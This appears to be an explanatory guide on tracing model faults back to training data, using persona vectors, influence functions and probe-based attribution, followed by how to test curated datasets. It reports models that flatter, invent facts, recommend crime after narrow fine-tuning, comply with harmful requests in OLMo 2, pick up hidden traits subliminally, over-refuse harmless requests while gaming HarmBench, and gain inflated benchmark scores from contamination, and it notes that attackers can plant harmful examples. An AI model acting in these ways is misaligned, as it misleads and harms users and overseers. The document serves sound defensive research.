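Sometimes a team discovers a fault only after training the model and has to work back to the examples that caused it. Reading the dataset works if those examples resemble the fault. For instance, if a support assistant flatters customers, a search for compliments will probably find the cause. But the examples that caused the fault may be about another subject, look acceptable, or contain nothing a person could interpret.

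### Narrow faults with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same effect with other subjects. The researchers used language models to write datasets in which an assistant gives wrong information in one field, such as car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

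Reinforcement learning produced the same result in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong information or vulnerable code. The effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Anyone reading the car dataset would notice the wrong advice, but would have little reason to expect a model trained on it to recommend crime. OpenAI looked for an explanation by examining GPT-4o's internal features with a sparse autoencoder. One feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters such as war criminals and fictional villains, became much stronger after training on wrong answers. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced them, almost completely in models trained on insecure code but less so in those trained on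 bad legal information. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to make the model imitate a bad character in general, not just give bad advice on cars.

In these experiments, the damage was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper on this work, reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment. A team that only needs to repair one model may therefore not have to find the bad examples. It does need to find them if it plans to reuse the dataset, or if the bad behaviour is too rare for the team to easily tell whether the repair worked.

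### Fine-tuning data that looks harmless

Fine-tuning a model on even good answers can weaken its safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made two fine-tuning sets from chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One set paired each question with its most upvoted answer, and the other with its most downvoted answer. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. People had written all the answers, so hidden traits passed on from another model could not explain the result.

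This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that correct answers did no harm. One possible explanation is that forum answers are less like an assistant's usual replies than OpenAI's synthetic answers are. Zhang and colleagues point out that training on a new kind of text can overwrite what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. They also cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues that found some loss of alignment after fine-tuning on harmless responses. The drug experiment in *Beyond Safe Data* showed a similar loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data.

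Changing the training settings may not fix an unwanted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how much each training step changes the model's parameters. No schedule clearly improved alignment while fitting the training data equally well. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the result is a reason to look at the data before spending long on the settings.

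### Subliminal learning

Training examples can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a "student" model on text generated by a "teacher" model that had a trait such as a preference for cats. Although the text was unrelated to the trait, the student could pick up the trait when both models started from the same base model. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

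Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model:

1. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discarded any reply that was badly formatted or contained anything except numbers and separators. They kept 10,000 valid examples.
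3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these sequences, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, and generated 100 answers to each.

Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4%. That figure rose to 97.9% when Nief and colleagues changed the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) in both training and testing to tell the model that it was ChatGPT.

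The effect was also fragile. These students were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. With the usual Qwen prompt, mentions of wolves peaked at rank 32 and dropped to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. The student that had mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when tested without a system prompt. There was no effect for some animals, such as dolphins, or in Llama 3.1.

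Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. If the conclusion is right, small teams are more at risk than large developers, because small teams are more likely to rely on LoRA.

A student model can acquire a teacher model's preference for wolves by training on number sequences the teacher generated, and nobody could find that preference by reading the numbers. A team can reduce the risk by generating training data with a model from a different family than the student, and by testing the student for any unwanted behaviours the teacher is known to have. Attackers can also plant harmful examples, and they have good reason to make them look ordinary.

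### Persona vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, known as activations. A trait such as flattery often corresponds roughly to a direction among these activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find that direction from a short description of the trait. Software writes prompts that produce opposite behaviours, such as flattering and frank replies, and subtracts one average from the other:

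v = mean activation of flattering replies − mean activation of frank replies.

Adding v to the model's activations should make it flatter people more, which provides a check that the vector represents the intended trait.

The vector can then score training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula, known as the projection difference:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

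Here x is the request, y is the response in the dataset, y′ is the model's own response to the same request, and a is the average activation. Suppose activations have only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the dataset's response has activations (3, 2) and the model's own has (2, 1), the difference is (1, 1) and the score is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the model's own response were just as flattering, the score would be about zero, and the example would not teach the model to flatter more. A team can therefore calculate the average score over a dataset before training to predict how training will change the trait.

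Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Training on the highest-scoring samples produced models that showed more of the trait than training on random samples did, and training on the lowest-scoring samples usually produced models that showed less. The results were similar even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait.

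Some of the high-scoring samples would be hard to spot by reading. Requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions made models more likely to invent facts. If the support company's staff often guessed which order a customer meant, those exchanges might teach the assistant to make up order details, even if most of the guesses were right.

A team can also keep the suspect data and add the vector for the bad trait to the model's activations during training, so that the parameters don't have to change as much to fit the bad examples. When Anthropic did this and stopped adding the vector after training, the model showed less of the trait, and its MMLU score barely fell. Subtracting the vector from a finished model also reduced the trait but made the model less capable.

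### Influence functions

The persona vector method only compares activations, while influence functions estimate how the model's parameters, and therefore its behaviour, would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

Let L be the average loss over the training set, L_z the loss on example z, and φ a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply. At the end of training, the gradient of L (the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter) should be zero. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves the parameters by an amount Δθ, until the slopes balance again:

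H Δθ + ε ∇L_z = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L_z.

The influence of z is the resulting change in φ for each unit of extra weight:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z.

The gradient ∇L_z gives the slope of the example's loss for each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that would make the model fit the other examples much worse. ∇φ gives the effect of each parameter on the behaviour.

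Take a model with two parameters, trained on 1,000 examples. Suppose ∇φ is (2, 1), and H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹ has 1/4 and 1. For example B in the table,

I = −[2 × (1/4) × 0 + 1 × 1 × (−3)] = 3.

| Example | ∇L_z | Score without the Hessian | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| B | (0, −3) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (4, 2) | −10 | −4 |

B has more influence on the behaviour than A, because the rest of the data resists changes to the first parameter four times as strongly as changes to the second. Comparing only the gradients would make A look most responsible. Deleting B lowers its weight by 1/1,000 and should reduce φ by about 0.003. Deleting C should increase φ by about 0.004, because training on C weakens the behaviour.

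For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which handles the matrix in smaller parts, or ignore the Hessian and compare gradients directly. They often also limit the calculation to the LoRA parameters. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that any change to an example's weight in the training loss is tiny. Deleting a fifth of a dataset is a large change, so the predicted effect may be wrong.

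The choice of φ matters too. Kowal and colleagues studied a model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When they used it as the target, ordinary influence functions matched this incidental wording instead of the violence, and pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

The paper's alternative, Concept Influence, combines influence functions with persona vectors. It sets φ to the model's activation along a persona vector, such as the one for "evil", and keeps the rest of the formula. For the same answer, it identified examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the harmful half of the dataset.

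### Probe-based attribution

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, developed a method for preference data. It starts with a prompt p that the model answered one way before preference training (r₀) and another way afterwards (r₁). Feeding both answers through the earlier model gives

behaviour vector = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀).

Each training pair, with its own prompt q, gets a similar vector:

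pair vector = a(q, chosen) − a(q, rejected).

The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means the pair pushed the model in the direction its behaviour changed. To trace a general behaviour instead of one answer, Xiao and Aranguri average the behaviour vectors from many prompts into a "probe".

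The method can also reveal changes nobody thought to look for, which persona vectors can't do. Xiao and Aranguri compared 350 random user prompts with 350 random training pairs, then sorted both so that prompts and pairs with similar scores were next to each other. One group showed that preference training had taught the model to put titles in bold, and another showed that it now gave longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before preference training and now answered. A person still had to read each group to work out what it meant.

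### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

The harmful answers came from OLMo 2, an open model that Ai2 trained in the usual way, so they are a more realistic test than a fault planted by researchers. To make its 378,341 preference pairs, Ai2 collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, Ai2 used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

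After training on these pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused most plain harmful requests. But when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, it complied with the harmful request 7.63% of the time, which it almost never did before preference training. Ordinary safety tests could easily miss this because they usually present the harmful request alone.

Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts that triggered the unwanted behaviour and used it to rank every preference pair. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. They then removed or reversed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training from the same starting point. The table compares the probe with three other ways of ranking the pairs. The last three columns show how often the retrained model gave harmful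 answers.

| Ranking | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity | $320 | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Probe | $30 | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Language model judging toxicity | $500 | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

The probe gave the best result when Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset. Removing the pairs it selected cut harmful answers by 63%, and reversing them cut harmful answers by 78%. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, the toxicity judge and gradient similarity both did better than the probe. A judge is therefore a sensible first choice for a fault it can recognise, especially if the team wants to discard as little data as possible.

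Reversing 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers, to 4.96%, so not all of the 78% comes from finding the right pairs. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The published error ranges cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%.

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs did not harm maths or instruction following, but refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2%. Reversing those pairs instead lowered the maths score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of safe requests to 11.2%. Reversing random pairs did almost as much damage, so the number of reversals probably caused much of the harm, rather than the choice of pairs.

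The $30 covers only the ranking, which took about 12 hours on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. To find the 150 prompts for the probe, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and tested each with and without the added instruction, on the models from before and after preference training, 100 times per combination. Another language model then scored the resulting 3.2 million responses for toxicity. A team that already has examples of the fault from its users could avoid much of this expense.

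The ranking also showed that some of the 20 source models had supplied far more of the suspect winners than others. With the main probe, removing every pair from the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to 2.33%. With a variant that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest match, the rate fell to 1.17%. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would mean removing about 76,000 pairs. The measure is drastic, but simple to apply if the dataset records which model wrote each response.

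### Concept Influence compared with cheaper methods

Kowal and colleagues compared four methods on datasets that were half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school maths. They ranked the examples, removed different shares from the top or bottom of the list, and retrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

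| Method | What it compares | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | The example's activations with the persona vector | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The same, minus the activations of the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | Gradients of the example and of a test answer, adjusted by the Hessian | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | The same, but with the persona vector instead of the test answer | 1,170 seconds |

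At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 13 days with influence functions. These times exclude computing the approximate inverse Hessian that the slower methods need first.

Concept Influence was the best method at separating the harmful examples from the rest on all four datasets. Training only on the 10% to 20% of examples that Concept Influence or another method ranked highest could make a model more "evil", as scored by a language model, than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and about ten times as high with the selected examples.

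The methods that need less compute worked well when the bad examples resembled the bad behaviour, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. Before training, the model doesn't represent wrong arithmetic as evil, so its activations do little to predict how training on those mistakes will change it. Gradients seem to capture more of that change.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the improvement may come from using less data, since harmful behaviour rose with the amount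 of training. But the vector filter had the best overall results here and needs the least compute, so it is reasonable to try first on ordinary fine-tuning data.

### Which bad advice does the damage

Even when every example in a dataset is bad, some may matter much more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each. A language model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned. It had judged more than 95% of the Olmo model's answers aligned before fine-tuning.

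To calculate influence, Paulo and colleagues weighted each answer by its alignment score minus the average score for that question. The gradients therefore reflected the difference between good and bad answers rather than what all the answers had in common, such as being in English. They tried several ways of choosing 20% of the training data (1,180 examples) to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each. WildGuard, in the last two rows, is a public classifier for harmful text.

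| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| 20% at random | About 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

Influence scores revealed differences that the classifier missed, but removing the worst-scoring fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model. This method would not repair the dataset well, because the remaining advice is also wrong. OpenAI's 120 correct examples reduced misalignment far more, although they were used on a different model and a different kind of bad data.

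In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, and influence functions did so less well. Yet removing the examples with the most influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard flagged. This suggests that identifying bad advice is related to, but separate from, identifying the examples that contribute most to misalignment.

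To find out what made some examples so influential, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each one for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately related to influence. For example, one of the most influential answers told a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist, while one of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But choosing training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence did, so the ratings left out something important.

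The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, while for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect, and scores from models in the same family did not transfer more reliably. A team should therefore calculate influence with the model it intends to repair, even if a smaller one would need less compute.

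Paulo and colleagues don't report how much compute the calculations took. They found that comparing gradients without the Hessian was much faster than EK-FAC and almost as effective, so they used the faster method for the experiments on other models.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can trace the same behaviour to different training examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

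In one test, researchers picked two training examples at random and used one method's scores to predict which example another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's rankings with more than 75% accuracy. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used embeddings and the other used shared words. The rankings of whole datasets agreed even less, and those based on gradients and embeddings had almost no correlation with each other.

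Repeated prompt templates often distorted the results of word-based methods. The other methods sometimes grouped examples by what the assistant was doing, even when the subjects were unrelated. For instance, they grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the flagged examples, so their comparison can't show which method is right. It does suggest that using a fast method to shortlist examples for a slower one from another family is risky, because the fast method may discard the examples that the slower one would have ranked first. If a team has time to run two methods, agreement between methods from different families is better evidence than agreement within one family.

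### Confirming the cause

Most attribution methods score examples one at a time, but the effects of examples don't simply add up. In the career-advice experiment, training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) caused about as much misalignment as training on all of it. Removing the other 95% therefore made almost no difference, even though those examples could have caused the same fault on their own. Paulo and colleagues say that their influence scores can't detect these interactions.

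Near copies cause a similar problem. If the support dataset contains 50 versions of one flattering template, deleting the highest-ranked version will change little because the model will still learn the habit from the other 49. A team should therefore remove a suspect example together with all its near copies. OLMo 2 may also have had a threshold for how many pairs had to be reversed, since reversing the probe's top 12,000 left the harmful rate at 6.33%, while reversing 30,000 lowered it to 1.66%.

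The only way to confirm a cause is to change the suspect data and retrain. Suppose the support company's fine-tuned assistant flatters customers in 30% of its replies, and the team uses a persona vector to flag 600 of the 30,000 exchanges. The team trains one version without those 600 and another without 600 exchanges chosen at random, using at least three random seeds for each. If flattery drops to 12% without the suspect exchanges but stays near 30% without the random ones, the suspect exchanges are a cause. They may not be the only cause, because the remaining 12% must come from other exchanges or from earlier training.

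The test prompts should differ from those used to find the suspect training examples. Otherwise the team won't know whether the examples affect the model's behaviour on other prompts too. Paulo and colleagues checked this by calculating influence from half of their questions and testing on all of them, and the results were much the same.

Retraining is affordable for a LoRA model with a few thousand examples, but not for a full pretraining run. A team that suspects its pretraining data can experiment on a smaller model, though the result is less certain because Paulo and colleagues found differences between models. It may be cheaper to correct the behaviour with new fine-tuning examples and test the suspect documents later, before the next large run.

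### Code libraries

Bergson, an open-source library released in 2026, is the most convenient starting point for influence functions. Paulo and colleagues used it for their study, and several of them helped write the library. It takes a model, the training examples and a set of answers that represent the behaviour, and returns a score for each training example. It supports EK-FAC and the comparison of gradients, which needs less compute.

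Persona vectors require less software. The code for Anthropic's method is public, and Kowal and colleagues used it for their experiments. A team can also write a basic version by running two contrasting groups of replies through an open model, saving the activations from one layer and subtracting one group's average from the other's. With small changes, the same script can calculate Xiao and Aranguri's pair scores. None of these methods works with a model available only through a company's website or programming interface, because they require its activations or gradients.

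Schoenegger and Roth have released the code for their comparison, which can be used to check whether two methods agree on a particular dataset. When a collection is too large for any of these calculations, OLMoTrace can search trillions of training tokens for text that shares wording with a model's output. It can find the source of a copied sentence, but it would not trace a model's plan to rob a bank back to training examples that give bad car advice.

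## Testing whether the curated data worked

Retraining without the suspect examples can confirm that they caused a particular fault. Before adopting the new dataset, a team also needs to know whether the change made the model worse in other ways, and whether training on less data would have had the same effect regardless of which examples were removed.

Suppose the support company cuts its 30,000 exchanges to 24,000 by dropping near copies and flattering answers. It first writes down that it expects flattery to fall from 30% of replies to under 15%, accuracy on questions about orders to fall by no more than 3 points, and refusals of harmless requests to rise by no more than 1 point. Writing this down early stops the team from picking whichever score happened to improve as its measure of success. In an August 2026 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues made each AI agent describe its method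 in full before training, and froze the description before any results came in.

The company then trains separately on the original set, the curated set and a random sample of the original that is the same size as the curated set, using the same training recipe and total number of training tokens each time.

| Comparison | What it tells the team |
|---|---|
| Curated and original | Whether the new dataset is better overall, for whatever reason |
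| Random and original | How much of the change comes from having fewer distinct examples |
| Curated and random | Whether the choice of examples mattered |
| Repeated runs on one dataset | How large a difference chance alone can produce |

Flattering answers tend to be long, so the random set should match the curated one in tokens rather than in number of exchanges. With a fixed token budget, training makes about 1.25 passes over each smaller set for every pass over the original, so repetition can't explain a difference between the two smaller sets. The random control can change the conclusion. In the OLMo 2 experiment, even reversing random preference pairs reduced harmful answers, so comparing only with the original model would have made the ranking method appear responsible for that reduction.

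If the team adds text, the control should add the same amount of ordinary text. If a language model rewrites the examples, the control can be a plain paraphrase of them by the same model, which separates the effect of the intended change from the effect of the model's writing style.

Each dataset needs several training runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and any random starting values. The team should also draw a new random subset for each run, in case one draw is unusually good or bad.

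### How many questions

Suppose two models each answer n questions and score about p. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If two models each answer 200 questions and score near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is 1.96 × √(0.5/200), or about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points requires about 2,100 questions per model.

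Giving both models the same questions helps, because only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in scores. If these make up a share d of the questions and the scores are close, the margin is about 1.96 × √(d/n). The last column of the table assumes d is 20%.

| Questions per model | Margin, different questions | Margin, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points | 6.2 points |
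| 500 | 6.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,100 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |

A team that sets a 3-point margin will miss a true 3-point loss about half the time, because the measured loss will come out below 3 points. To detect such a loss 80% of the time, the team would need to test each model on about 4,400 separate questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains in more detail how to plan such comparisons.

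Questions made from one template provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Twenty scenarios, each written with 50 different names, make 1,000 prompts, but a model that mishandles one version of a scenario will probably mishandle most of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore counted scenarios rather than prompts when they decided whether a test was large enough.

Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters three times on each of 25 datasets, and found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs on most tests. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the difference between two datasets is 5.5 points with one run per dataset and at least 3.2 points with three.

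Trying many versions and reporting the best also inflates the result. A single score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If 150 equally good models had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 9 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results, where they picked the winner from roughly 150 methods. They used a separate test to choose among the leading methods, then ran an audit that played no part in the choice.

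### A capability check that missed large losses

To catch fixes that made a model less capable, that study tested every method on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's interval.

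The winning methods passed the IFEval check for all ten behaviours, but the score fell in every case, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 prompts, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but can't show that ability is unchanged.

The small sample is only part of the problem, because checking whether the intervals overlap is also too strict. Two intervals of ±6 points stop overlapping when the scores are more than 12 points apart, but the margin on the difference is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5. An ordinary test of the difference would therefore have detected drops larger than about 8 or 9 points, including all five of the large ones. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison would probably have been even more sensitive. All ten scores also fell, which is further evidence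 of a real decline. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, this would have happened about once in a thousand times, although some runs shared a model, so they weren't fully independent.

A better rule is for the team to first set the largest loss it will accept. If that is 3 points, the curated model passes only when the whole interval for the difference lies above −3. With a small test, a model then fails for lack of evidence, whereas the study's rule makes a small test easier to pass. The study used small samples because the check had to run in minutes for every method. A team can use a quick check during the search and a large one for the few finalists, since MMLU alone has 14,042 test questions.

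Over-refusal needs its own test because a model that refuses everything looks safe when tested only on harmful requests. Chen and colleagues had several agents improve a model's score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, while a separate check measured how often the model refused harmless ones. The methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect HarmBench score, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The lowest share of harmless requests that a model answered was 6%, and passing required at least 58%.

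### Using small models to choose data for large ones

Few teams can afford to train several full-sized models to compare pretraining datasets. They usually train a small model on each dataset and assume that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption with 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They ranked the datasets by the small models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests, then checked whether each pair of datasets ranked in the same order for the 1-billion-parameter models.

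Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for training a larger model in about 80% of 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extending it to the larger size was no more accurate for the same compute, in any of the eight versions tested.

How reliably small models predicted results depended heavily on the test. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, while even fairly large ones were poor predictors for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Recording the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, often improved the predictions. On two programming tests that were too hard for the small models, this raised the share of correct predictions from about chance to 80%. It did not help with two maths tests.

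Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, improved on this by running small models on worked solutions written by a stronger model. They measured how often the next token of the solution was among the small model's top five predictions, giving common tokens more weight. The measure ranked over 85% of the *DataDecide* pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the compute needed to train the large model. This accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because they picked the best of 80 measures on these same datasets.

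The best curation choice for a small model can be the wrong one for a larger model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes over a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24, while a model with 80 million did better with 24. Larger models can memorise more, so testing on a small model may lead developers to repeat data too many times when training a larger one.

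The training recipe can also reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared the DataComp-LM dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. The original won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. A simplified formula for a single training step shows why. If η is the learning rate, the loss on test text changes by roughly

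−ηa + ½η²c,

where a measures how well the training data points the model towards the test text, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose dataset A has a = 2 and c = 8, and dataset B has a = 1.5 and c = 2.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.14 | A |
| 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.36 | B |

Wang and colleagues argue that datasets should be compared using the settings that suit each one, since developers tune the settings before a full run anyway. As a shortcut, they suggest training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the second term hardly matters. The small models then perform poorly, but only their ranking matters. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the small models and separately tuned larger models rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92.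 These experiments used a single pass over the data, so they don't show whether the shortcut works when text repeats.

For fine-tuning, a team can try the same three or four learning rates on every dataset, choose the best rate for each using questions left out of the final test, and compare the datasets at those rates. Every dataset then gets the same amount of tuning, and the comparison doesn't favour the one that happened to suit the old settings.

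Most of this evidence comes from target models of about 1 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) extends some predictions from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but its direct ranking of datasets stops at 1.2 billion. These studies also measure ability, so they provide little evidence about whether a small model can predict how data will affect flattery or refusals. An 80% success rate is good enough for discarding weak candidates, but the best two or three datasets are worth testing in a larger trial.

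### Test questions in the training data

A curated dataset can raise a model's score because it contains the test. This is called contamination, and it can affect the curated set more than the original, because a filter that favours clear questions and answers also favours pages that quote exams. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), mixing three copies of six benchmarks into about 10,000 clean examples gave an average score of 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for 1.2 million.

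The usual check looks for word sequences (n-grams) that the training data shares with the test. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical procedure:

1. Convert the test questions to lower case, split them into words, and drop very common ones such as "the".
2. List every run of 13 words, leaving out standard exam instructions.
3. Delete any run that also appears in the benchmark's own training questions, since it doesn't identify the test.
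4. Store the rest as hashes and look for the same hashes in the training data.

Ettinger and colleagues built a faster tool for large collections, called decon, which checks n-grams at regular intervals and examines the surrounding text only after a match. They used it mainly on midtraining data, because models memorise most strongly near the end of training. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, decon tests a run of eight tokens at every third position, so any copied stretch of ten or more tokens must contain a tested run. After a match, the tool calculates how much of the question, answer and passage the document shares, giving rare words more weight, and reports any overlap of 0.8 or more. The Jais developers first merged variant forms of Arabic letters, which would otherwise have hidden matches.

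*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports using a modified version of decon to compare all the training data for a family of open models with 208 benchmarks. The tool flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The real level of contamination could be higher, because the method finds close copies but not paraphrases or translations.

Changing one word in a text alters every eight-word run that contains it, up to eight in all, so changing every eighth word leaves no run intact. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maths problem in which ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", rewritten so that they "produce 16 eggs each day" and the arithmetic stays the same. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 28.7% on the set of problems this example comes from, and 95.3% after training on rewritten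 versions of them. Nobody would train on a whole rewritten test by accident, so this result shows how large the effect can get rather than its usual size.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's training data contained many questions equivalent to test questions, despite Ai2's filtering. Fine-tuning on a realistic number of them raised scores even on other questions from the same benchmark. In controlled experiments, the score on MuSR, a reasoning test, rose by up to 22 points while the score on a similar control test stayed flat. A team can make the same comparison by also reporting the score on a second test from the same field. If only the first score rises, the model may have learned the style of that test.

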